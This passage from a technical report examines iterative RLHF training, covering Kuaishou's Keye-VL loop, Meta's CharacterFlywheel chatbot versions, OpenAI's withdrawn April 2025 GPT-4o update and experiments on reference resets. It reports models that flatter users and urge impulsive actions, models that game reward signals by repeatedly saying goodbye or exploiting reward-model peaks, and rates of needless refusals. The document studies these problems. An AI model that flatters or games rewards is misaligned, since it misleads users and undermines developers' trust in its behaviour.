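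Kuaishou used a similar loop for Keye-VL 1.5, an 8-billion-parameter video and image model from 2025, to get past a limit in its SFT model's performance. The developers trained an SFT model on worked reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The algorithm they describe clips updates but has no KL term. The new policy then answered the SFT questions again, and a reward model scored the results. Each new answer that scored better than the existing one replaced it in the SFT data. The developers trained a new SFT model on the updated data and started the next reinforcement learning run from that model.

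Kuaishou also used that SFT model to select problems for the next run, keeping those it solved in some attempts but not all, since the others would give no signal. In a test on about 8,000 training problems, the model failed all four attempts on 25.6%. A hint about the central concept lowered that to 13.4%, and Kuaishou trained on answers written with the smallest hint that worked.

After one round of this loop and a second reinforcement-learning run, the model averaged 62.24 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.37 for reinforcement learning applied directly to the earlier Keye-VL preview model. Both runs used the same reinforcement-learning dataset, but the iterated model had an extra training phase, so some of the 1.87-point gain may come from more training rather than the restart.

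The improved SFT data raised the average score on OpenCompass, a collection of image and text benchmarks, from 75.3 to 76.3 even before the second run. Scores rose on seven of the nine tests but fell by about half a point each on MMMU, which covers university subjects, and on a text-recognition test.

In Keye-VL's loop, a learned reward model decides which answers enter the SFT data, so its preferences can pass from round to round even though the reinforcement learning in between uses verified answers. ByteDance's verifiers largely avoid this risk. Kuaishou had found that the reward model favoured long responses, and finished its supervised training on pairs in which the better response was the shorter one. If some of the bias remained, each replacement would still tend to make the SFT answers longer, and the next policy would start from a model trained on those answers.

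## Rounds trained on live user traffic

Once a chatbot is public, its developers can train the next version on what people wrote to the current one and how they reacted to its answers. Meta did this with a social chat model and reports higher engagement for most of the eight versions it deployed. OpenAI included users' ratings in the rewards for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users.

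### Meta's character chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed V1 to V7 mainly with internal testers, opened the product to the public on 29 July 2024, and released V8 to V15 between August 2024 and March 2025.

Meta's target was engagement, which it measured in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days in a test week on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. Neither metric measures whether the conversations did people any good, since someone who sends a character twice as many messages may be enjoying it more or finding it hard to stop.

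Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. Filter recent conversations for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicates and rebalance the rest, so that no character supplies more than 3% of them.
2. Have annotators compare pairs of responses, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers.
3. Retrain the reward models on all the comparisons so far.
4. Build a new rejection-sampling set from the latest user prompts.
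5. Run SFT, then a small amount of DPO for urgent safety and style fixes, then reinforcement learning.
6. Pick a checkpoint using offline tests and try it in a seven-day A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new model and others to the current one.

The main reward models, which Meta calls preference models, start from Llama 3.1 70B. The pointwise model scores one response at a time, and the pairwise model compares two responses and predicts which is better. Meta uses only the pointwise model in reinforcement learning but evaluates the finished policy with both. As with the second reward models that Anthropic and the Llama 2 team used as checks, the pairwise model may make the same mistakes as the pointwise model.

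For the rejection-sampling set, the researchers chose a suitable model for each prompt from a pool that included 405B versions they never deployed. They kept the best response only if its score passed a threshold. The deployed 70B model therefore learned partly from larger models, as Llama 2's smaller models had.

### What connects one version to the next

Nie and colleagues write that training starts with SFT on "the Llama 3.1 70B checkpoint". This is a general description, and they don't list a starting checkpoint for each version. If it applies to every version, each one started from Llama's weights rather than the previous version's, as in Llama 3's own rounds. The checkpoint was probably the pretrained model, since the SFT mixture includes Llama 3.1's SFT data.

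The earliest versions probably started from a model other than Llama 3.1, since V1 dates from March 2024, four months before Meta released Llama 3.1. MMLU scores rose from 72.3% to 80.3% between V2 and V3, and from 79.5% to 83.2% between V7 and V8, which would fit a change of base model. Some of the progress between versions may therefore have come from better pretraining.

During reinforcement learning, Meta used an exponential moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints as the reference. The initial checkpoint was presumably the model produced by DPO. If so, the average restarted with each version, and the KL penalty limited movement within a run, but no part of the training measured the distance from earlier versions. Meta doesn't disclose the averaging rate or the KL coefficient.

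Habits could still pass between versions through the prompts. Each reinforcement learning prompt comes from a real conversation, so it usually contains replies from an earlier model, and language models tend to copy the style of preceding turns. The researchers tested this by removing all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They now clean the prompts as well. Removing overused phrases from the SFT data and the prompts made those phrases 60% less common in live traffic.

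Recent prompts still help. In one A/B test, the researchers started from the same checkpoint and trained one model on prompts from the latest model's traffic and another on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is one of the paper's cleaner results, and it supports collecting new conversations for every round, whichever reference is used.

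The evidence for refreshing the reward model is harder to interpret. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in October's. On conversations that annotators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than chance. Adding the October batch to the training data raised the two October figures to 72.1% and 64.4%, respectively.

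This result may directly measure reward-model mismatch, but memorisation could produce the same pattern if the training data included the test comparisons. Nie and colleagues don't say whether it did. In a separate experiment where they did split the data, the trained pointwise models matched a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time.

### What the A/B tests measured

The table shows the change in engagement for each deployed version and how often the pointwise reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old one's.

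| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic | Reward-model win rate, user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8, August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| V9, September | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| V10, September | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| V11, October | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| V12, November | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| V13, January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
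| V14, February | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| V15, March | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements, all except V12. Counting V8 is a little generous, because its breadth fell slightly and its gain in depth could be due to chance. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) made statistically significant gains on both measures.

Some of the gains came from new features. V9 let users ask for images, which accounted for that version's entire 1.7% gain in breadth. V10 began offering images unprompted, which the researchers call the main driver of its engagement. These two results are therefore weak evidence of whether another round of preference training helps.

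Depth can also mislead because it leaves out inactive users. If three users send 20, 20 and 2 messages, the average is 14. If the third user stops using the product, the average rises to 20, although nobody has written more. This effect probably doesn't explain the large gains in V11, V13 and V14, since breadth rose too.

A/B tests between neighbouring versions are also poorly suited to detecting drift. If each version had been tested against the one before and the effects had lasted, the eight lifts would compound to about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. But the paper reports no test of V15 against V7 or V8. Such a test would show whether the weekly gains accumulated. If tone were measured, it could also reveal a slow change too small to notice in any single comparison.

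### V12 and the 65% limit

The researchers attribute V12's failure to overoptimisation. Its win rate under the reward model was 70.7% on user traffic, the highest of any version, while its win rate on internal traffic fell to 43.7%. The pairwise model did little to reveal the problem, since V12's win rate under that model was also high on user traffic, at 66.8%. Meta then capped reward-model win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal.

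The 65% limit doesn't separate good versions from bad ones very well. V14 exceeded it, with a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic, and brought the largest gain in breadth. V11 also exceeded it and did well. The gap in win rate between the two kinds of traffic looks more informative. It was 27 points for V12, the version that failed, and at most 11 for any other version, though a single failure is too little to establish a rule.

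Like a moving reference, the limit constrains each step but not the total change. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points. If eight successive versions each gained that much on a fixed scale, the last would beat the original 96% of the time, even though no version broke the limit.

### Changes in style and skills

The next table uses the paper's version-by-version results because the main text gives some percentages for the wrong measures. For example, the 238.5% change it reports for emojis matches the rise in lists.

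| Measure | Early version | V8, the first after launch | Last version reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 59.2% (V2) | 81.1% | 86.7% (V14) |
| Average response length, in tokens | 51.9 (V1) | 67.8 | 44.8 (V15) |
| Responses containing a list | 3.9% (V2) | 1.2% | 13.2% (V15) |
| Responses containing an emoji | 27.8% (V1) | 22.7% | 16.7% (V12) |
| Responses with positive sentiment | 47.3% (V1) | 63.0% | None after V8 |
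| Needless refusals, internal traffic | 19.6% (V1) | 21.5% | 14.6% (V15) |
| Short Python problems (MBPP) | 65.2% (V2) | 70.0% | 55.8% (V14) |

The often-quoted rise in instruction following, from 59.2% to 84.8%, happened between V2 and V7, before the public launch, so live traffic can't have caused it. The share of responses that violated a character's instructions, which was measured separately, fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. The researchers attribute the drop to annotators, who marked violations and rewrote those responses.

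After launch, the model's answers became shorter, unlike Llama 2's, and needless refusals on user traffic fell from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15. The paper doesn't report how often the model answered requests it should have refused, so readers can't tell whether it got better at judging requests or just complied with more of them. The figures for positive sentiment stop at V8, so they don't show whether live traffic made the model more flattering.

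The fall in MBPP scores is the clearest regression among the live versions, although V8 and V14 scored the same on HumanEval, another coding test. Engagement tests would hardly detect a loss of coding skill, because people use the product to chat with fictional characters.

### User reactions as a reward

Meta also trained models to predict how users would react to a response, such as whether they would reply within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up or add a heart. It used only the reply and thumbs-up predictions, and only to help rank candidates for the rejection-sampling set. Nie and colleagues consider such models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because they are too easy to exploit. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to score pleasantries highly.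 Users also tend to reward the final answer rather than the useful clarifying question that preceded it.

Another Meta team did use reactions directly as a reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a response from the Meta AI assistant would receive a heart, which about one response in a thousand does. They then trained three policies from the same instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B model, each with a KL penalty towards that model. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts changed:

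| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live A/B test | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 280 extra hearts per million responses. Training for hearts led the most heavily optimised policy to sometimes say goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had given no sign of leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Both heart-trained policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone became more cheerful. Response length barely changed, so monitoring length alone would not have revealed these changes.

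Han and colleagues treat every prompt as an independent trial, but one user can send many prompts, so they underestimate the uncertainty in their results. This matters more for the 9.7% result than for the 28% result, which is stronger.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to 9to5Mac, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, so the problem may have started before the version OpenAI withdrew.

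OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that each update involves new post-training. The company takes a pretrained base model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. This suggests that the April model didn't inherit the previous version's weights, though it could still have picked up habits from earlier models through the responses they wrote for fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't mention a reference model or a KL penalty.

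The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how changes that are harmless alone can tip the balance together. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user feedback makes up a share w of the total reward, the frank answer leads by:

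(1 − w) · 1 − w · 2 = 1 − 3w

With w at 0.25, the frank answer, which is the better one, leads by 0.25 points. One change that raises w by 0.05 reduces the lead to 0.1, and a second puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, though its researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

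The A/B test was a weak check on this update, because the metrics OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. Flattery could also raise scores on the other listed metrics, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A short test can't show whether people come to distrust constant praise, and OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't fully accounted for how interactions change over time. Meta's engagement tests have a similar limitation, since they measure what the company is trying to increase.

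In response, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process, take hands-on testing more seriously and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to a system card passage that Willison quotes. In the *GPT-5 system card*, OpenAI claims significant progress in reducing sycophancy.

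*LLM Spirals of Delusion (2026)* reports that many users called the April model unusable because it flattered them excessively, yet in August many complained that GPT-5 lacked the personality of GPT-4o, to which they had become attached. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A developer who trains on user approval therefore has to decide which users, and which of their reactions, to count.

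### The reward signal or the anchor

The evidence points mainly to the reward signal. OpenAI's explanation is about how it combined its rewards. If the update did start from a pretrained model, drift in the weights can't have built up over successive updates. Han and colleagues' experiment also shows that weighting user reactions more heavily can change a model's personality when the starting checkpoint and the reference stay the same.

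A weak anchor may still have contributed. In the example above, a KL penalty can't make the frank answer score higher, but it can limit how far the policy shifts toward the flattering one. At the optimum, a lead of 0.05 points multiplies the flattering answer's odds by 2.7 when β is 0.05 and by only 1.1 when β is 0.5. The stronger penalty would limit useful changes just as much. Han and colleagues didn't vary the penalty, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it used one.

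A strong anchor also helps only if the reference isn't sycophantic itself. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on checkpoints from SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three model families with published training stages. In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Holding these models closer to their SFT checkpoints would have left most of the sycophancy in place.

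The largest increase after SFT came in OLMo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning, where agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Ai2 removed the KL penalty from that stage in its reasoning models. It is unclear whether this contributed to the increase, because Yang and colleagues didn't test the penalty separately, and the score for social sycophancy, such as needless validation of the user, fell slightly in the same stage. Their results also don't rule out user ratings as a cause of GPT-4o's behaviour, since Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 didn't learn from thumbs-ups from live users.

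## Controlled experiments on reference updates and reward-model refresh

Controlled experiments show fairly consistently that refreshing the reward model helps, but they give conflicting results on updating the reference. Most of them, including Gao and colleagues' study, treat a large "gold" reward model as the ground truth and train a smaller one on its preference labels.

### Old comparisons and old policies

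Wolf and colleagues changed one choice at a time over four rounds. In each round, the latest version of a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They used eight random seeds for nearly every configuration.

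The first experiment tested three ways of combining preference comparisons across rounds, with every round's policy starting from the SFT model. In round one, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the SFT model. By round four, it stayed positive at those distances under all three methods. Training on all the comparisons collected so far gave the highest gold scores, with most of the advantage between 50 and 200 nats. A fixed-size sample from all rounds came second, slightly ahead of using only the newest comparisons.

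These runs help separate the effect of newer responses from the effect of more data. A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons gets 1,000 in every round, so its improvement between rounds one and four can't come from extra data. It probably comes from using responses generated by an optimised policy instead of the SFT model. This is cleaner evidence for a refresh than Anthropic's equal-size comparison, in which a third of the mixed data came from rejection sampling, although this configuration had only four seeds. A reward model trained on the comparisons from all rounds has 4,000 by round four, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its better performance to the larger amount of data. When the total was held at 1,000, mixing in older comparisons helped only a little, so they seem to be worth keeping mainly because they add data.

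Combining the reward models worked less well than training on all the comparisons. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far did about as well as using the newest one. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to training on all the comparisons by round four. Both of these methods require running every earlier reward model during PPO, which adds compute each round.

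The starting checkpoint made a large difference, and policies that restarted from the SFT model did best. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights overoptimised in rounds one and two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of entropy from prolonged optimisation. Policies that restarted from the SFT model, with reward models trained on the same kind of sampled data, improved every round. Starting between the last policy and that policy's own starting point brought steady improvement on average, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. These runs did much better with the larger reward model, and the researchers think such runs might match the restarted ones after more rounds.

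The experiment provides very little evidence about which reference to use. With a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a policy that has moved 200 nats loses only 0.02 points of reward, so the starting weights and the amount of training controlled the drift, as in Anthropic's 2022 runs. Each round also ran for its full 6,000 steps, so a policy that continued from the last round started with any damage that had built up by the end of it. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for this reason. Their results are a strong argument against continuing from an overoptimised policy, but a weaker one against continuing from a carefully chosen checkpoint, as RLHF Workflow did.

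### Whether the loop settles down

Gains in Wolf and colleagues' runs levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in round four. Average scores understated the remaining problem, because two reward models can have similar averages but disagree about the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. The researchers rescaled both reward models' scores to mean 0 and variance 1, then compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round, the discrepancy fell and then rose again as the policy moved further away.

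More rounds might not remove the disagreement. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if developers would get the same model back after training a policy against it, collecting comparisons of that policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge on a stable model only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses, which is generally not true of PPO.

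The KL coefficient β affects how severe the failure is. At the optimum, raising a response's score by 0.001 multiplies its relative odds by 22,000 if β is 0.0001, but by only 1.01 if β is 0.1. PPO runs stop well short of the optimum for β = 0.0001, but a stronger penalty should still help successive reward models and policies settle.

### Resets with a frozen reward model

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests the effect of updating the reference more directly, because its reward model never changes during training. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries, and the researchers used these labels to train a reward model initialised from the SFT model. They then ran a simplified form of GRPO, either keeping the reference fixed or replacing it with the current policy every 200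 steps. They also compared ordinary DPO with TR-DPO (trust region DPO), which resets the reference during training. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the dataset's own.

| Policy | SFT model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets | DPO, fixed reference | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
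| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

With GRPO, resets added between 8 and 16 points for three of the four models and made almost no difference for the fourth. The researchers tuned the KL coefficient separately for resets and for the fixed reference, so a badly chosen penalty doesn't explain the fixed reference's lower scores.

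A weaker penalty can't explain the gain either. Five rounds of resets at β = 0.3 have the same optimum as a fixed reference at β = 0.06, according to the accumulation formula. When the researchers ran both settings on Pythia 1B, the trained reward model scored the two policies about equally after 1,200 steps, but the gold model scored the policy trained with resets significantly higher. Keeping the reference fixed and dividing β by i in round i also performed worse than resets, though the researchers tested that schedule only on Pythia 1B.

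They explain the difference by how sharply the reward changes around the policy. Just after a reset, the reward climbs quickly and the gradient is large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses also falls. The loss falls without retraining because the policy moves to responses that the reward model scores more accurately. They argue that a narrow peak in the reward is often a mistake, since very similar responses should rarely differ much in quality. A policy that settles on a broad plateau is safer, and the next reset then holds it near that plateau.

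This account fits the measurements, but the supporting proof covers policies that choose continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose tokens. The proof also doesn't rule out a broad plateau on which the reward model is wrong.

The gradient shrinks only after the reward has levelled off, which may be why longer intervals between resets worked better. The researchers settled on 200 steps because 400 made training too expensive.

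### Weaker results on general instructions

Resets helped much less when the same researchers moved from summaries to the general instructions in AlpacaFarm. GPT-4.1-nano labelled the preferences and judged the final answers. The researchers also added a method that has no reference model and penalises large gradients directly. The table shows the percentage of each Qwen 2.5 model's answers that beat the dataset's reference answers.

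| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty, no reference | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Resetting the reference did slightly better than keeping it fixed for the smallest model and worse for the other two. The runs lasted 500 steps for the 0.5B and 3B models and 1,000 for the 1.5B model. With 200 steps between resets, the shorter runs had at most two resets and the longer one at most four, with fewer if a run stopped early.

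The gradient penalty did best at every size. This supports the researchers' explanation that resets work by steering the policy towards flatter regions of the reward, since a method that does so directly should then work at least as well. The result also suggests that developers may be able to control overoptimisation without a reference model, although they lose a direct way to protect other skills.

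The researchers also ran the 1.5B pipeline three times, with a new SFT model and reward model each time. Resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, compared with 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% for the fixed reference, so they did better only in the third run. That was also the only run where resets beat the gradient penalty. It probably had the most accurate reward model, because the paper reports that resets beat the gradient penalty only with the strongest one.

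### Fixed and moving references on mathematics problems

In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found a clear advantage for a moving reference in experiments where a program checked the answers. They trained Gemma 1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model, to solve mathematics problems using a Python interpreter. In each of three rounds, they sampled 30 solutions to each of about 20,000 new problems, paired a correct solution with a wrong one, and trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that ignores the interpreter's output. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH.

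| Training | Reference | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | None | None | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| One round | SFT model | 0.1 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| Three rounds | SFT model throughout | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Three rounds | Previous round's policy | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Three rounds | Previous round's policy | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Three rounds | Previous round's policy | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |

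Xiong and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from the unpenalised objective in the theory section, but judging by their own figures, this is only part of the explanation. With a constant reward, three rounds with a moving reference at β = 0.5 have the same optimum as a fixed reference at about β = 0.17. That is a stronger total penalty than the fixed run's 0.1, yet the moving reference did better. These runs probably didn't reach their optima, so the path of training probably mattered, as it did with Reddit summaries.

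The fixed run also finished below the one-round model, although the two approaches are the same in round one, when the SFT model is the only possible reference. A fixed reference might limit later gains, but it shouldn't undo earlier ones. The drop is about 21 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, small enough to be partly noise. The gap between the two three-round runs at β = 0.1 is harder to attribute to noise, at 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. No fixed run used another value of β, so a weaker penalty might have narrowed this gap.

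The moving reference also made the model's solutions less varied. At β = 0.01, the first round brought the largest gain but later rounds added little. Xiong and colleagues think the policy lost diversity too quickly to produce useful new pairs. They partly avoided this by taking 10 of the 30 solutions for each problem from the previous round's model. When all 30 came from the current model, the final scores fell to 83.1% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH.

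As in *DeepSeekMath*, training made correct solutions more frequent but hardly widened the range of problems the model could solve. With more than 16 attempts per problem, the trained models and the SFT model solved about the same share.

These results support half of the theory section's prediction, namely that a moving reference does better on the trained task. The comparison covered only mathematics, so it can't show whether a fixed reference protects other skills.

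### Resets during DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* proposes TR-DPO, which updates the reference to reduce overoptimisation in DPO and to counter DPO's tendency to make preferred responses less probable. In the experiment on Reddit summaries, however, TR-DPO scored slightly below ordinary DPO on both Pythia models and slightly above it on both Qwen models. None of the differences exceeded 2 points.

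The researchers who ran that experiment speculate that DPO doesn't have the problem resets fix, because it doesn't use a separate reward model with sharp peaks for the policy to exploit. The training data may be just as important. GRPO samples new responses from the current policy after each reset, so its data keeps reflecting what the policy now writes. DPO on a fixed dataset reuses the same comparisons and counts them again relative to the new reference. Xiong and colleagues also used a form of DPO, but they collected new pairs every round, and their moving reference helped.

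### Passing on label noise

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) argue that repeatedly using the last policy as the reference carries errors from noisy labels into later rounds, causing performance to fluctuate and then decline. They propose using a weighted average of the policies trained so far instead. Before each new round, they freeze these policies and choose the weights so that the merged model favours the preferred responses. An extra term keeps the weights from concentrating on one policy.

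The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for three rounds on helpfulness prompts. After each round, UltraRM-13B ranked the policy's new responses, and they deliberately swapped some of the labels. GPT-4.1-nano then compared the final answers with the SFT model's. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Labels swapped | Last policy as reference, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Merged reference, round 3 | Gain from merging in round 3 |
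|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 70.8 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 68.4 | 8.7 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 58.9 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.1 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 46.4 | 3.6 |

Ordinary iterative DPO improved through all three rounds when no labels were swapped. With 10% or 30% swapped, it peaked in round two and then declined. That decline matches Fu and Xue's account, but they didn't run three rounds with the SFT model as a fixed reference, and more rounds of noisy labels might have hurt that run just as much. We can learn little about references from the bottom two rows, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, and at 70% most labels are wrong.

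The merged reference also gave a 6.9-point gain when no labels were swapped, so protection against noise can't be its only benefit. The gain also doesn't rise steadily with the noise. Like WARP and Meta's moving average, merging keeps the reference closer to earlier policies, which may reduce overoptimisation against UltraRM-13B. With 10% of the labels swapped, the ordinary method's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's answers fell from 28.7% in round two to 23.4% in round three. Growing length or other exploitation of the labelling model may therefore have caused some of the decline.

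Errors that point the same way every round may be more dangerous than random noise, because they grow as fast as the signal. A moving reference dampens errors that differ from round to round, relative to the signal (see the section on theory). After three equal rounds, the signal is three times as large as after one, while the accumulated independent error is typically only about 1.7 times as large.

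Developers can also adjust the loss to account for random label errors. rDPO does this by correcting the DPO loss for the share of labels that are swapped. In Fu and Xue's comparison with 10% of labels swapped, it reached 65.9% without a merged reference. With real labellers, developers would have to estimate the rate of swapped labels.

### How often to refresh

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compare collecting all the labels at once with updating the models as labels arrive. They train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned from real human feedback, plays the part of the labellers. Choices arrive in batches of 64, and the comparison includes four algorithms:

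| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | SFT model | Trained once on all choices | Trained once from the SFT model |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous period | Retrained from its initial weights every 400 batches, on all choices so far | Retrained from the SFT model every 400 batches |
| Online | Current policy | Adjusted after every batch | Adjusted after every batch |
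| Information-directed | Current policy, with pairs chosen using the reward model's uncertainty | Adjusted after every batch, along with an estimate of its uncertainty | Adjusted after every batch |

The full algorithm, in the last row, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. With 400 batches per period, the periodic algorithm refreshes its models only after 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 it would still be comparing the SFT model's responses, as the offline algorithm does.

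The tenfold saving reflects the combined effect of frequent updates, more informative pairs, and a change to the policy's training signal. For each prompt, the online algorithm samples 16 responses and trains on those with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, whereas the offline and periodic algorithms train on a random pair. The researchers also project that a million online choices would match a billion offline ones, but this extrapolates well beyond the 200,000 prompts they had for training.

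Asghari and colleagues say that periodic updating improves more on offline training as the periods get shorter, but that retraining from scratch each period then takes too much computation. At 400 batches per period, 200,000 choices require eight reward models, each trained on all the data so far. Training them takes about 14,000 batches in total, compared with about 3,100 for one pass through the data, and halving the period would nearly double the total. Continuous updating avoids this retraining but gives up the fresh starts that protected Wolf and colleagues' policies.

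Continuous training brought its own problem. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got much worse. Lowering the learning rate delayed the decline, and returning to an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both gave worse results than the researchers' solution. They add a small positive number, ε, to the training signal for every response:

signal = P(y preferred to y′) − 1/2 + ε

Suppose the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of winning. Without ε, training pushes that response up with strength 0.2 and the other down equally. With ε = 0.05 (an illustrative value), the pushes become 0.25 up and 0.15 down. Adding ε probably helps for the same reason as the likelihood term in Llama 3's DPO loss, by keeping probability from shifting to responses that nobody has compared.

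All four algorithms use a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference. Each time the periodic algorithm retrains the policy, it starts again from the SFT model. In the online algorithms, the reference keeps following the policy, and nothing pulls it back to the SFT model. The online algorithm's success shows that continuous updates can work with a moving reference and a learned reward, provided the reward model keeps up with the policy. The researchers didn't test the same update schedule with a fixed reference.

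### Adjusting the reward model without new labels

The reweighting that Ackermann and colleagues proposed in 2025, mentioned in the section on Llama 3, refreshes the reward model using only the comparisons developers already have. The standard weight for a pair is:

weight = [ π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x) ] / [ π_old(y⁺|x) · π_old(y⁻|x) ]

Here π_old is the policy that generated the responses. If the current policy is three times as likely as π_old to generate one response and twice as likely to generate the other, the pair gets a weight of six. This weighting reduces the need for new labels, but it can't provide information about responses that π_old never generated.

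The useful amount of data also shrinks quickly as the policy moves. If the log-probability ratios between the two policies follow a normal distribution, 100,000 weighted comparisons are about as informative as 1,800 unweighted ones at a KL divergence of 1 nat, and as only about 34 at 2 nats. Stiennon and colleagues' policies moved 14 and 18 nats, so developers would have to limit the weights, which leaves some of the mismatch in place. Reweighting should therefore be most useful between rounds of labelling, while the policy is still fairly close to the one that generated the data.

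### Why the results conflict

The experiments on moving the reference differ in so many ways that no single explanation accounts for all of them:

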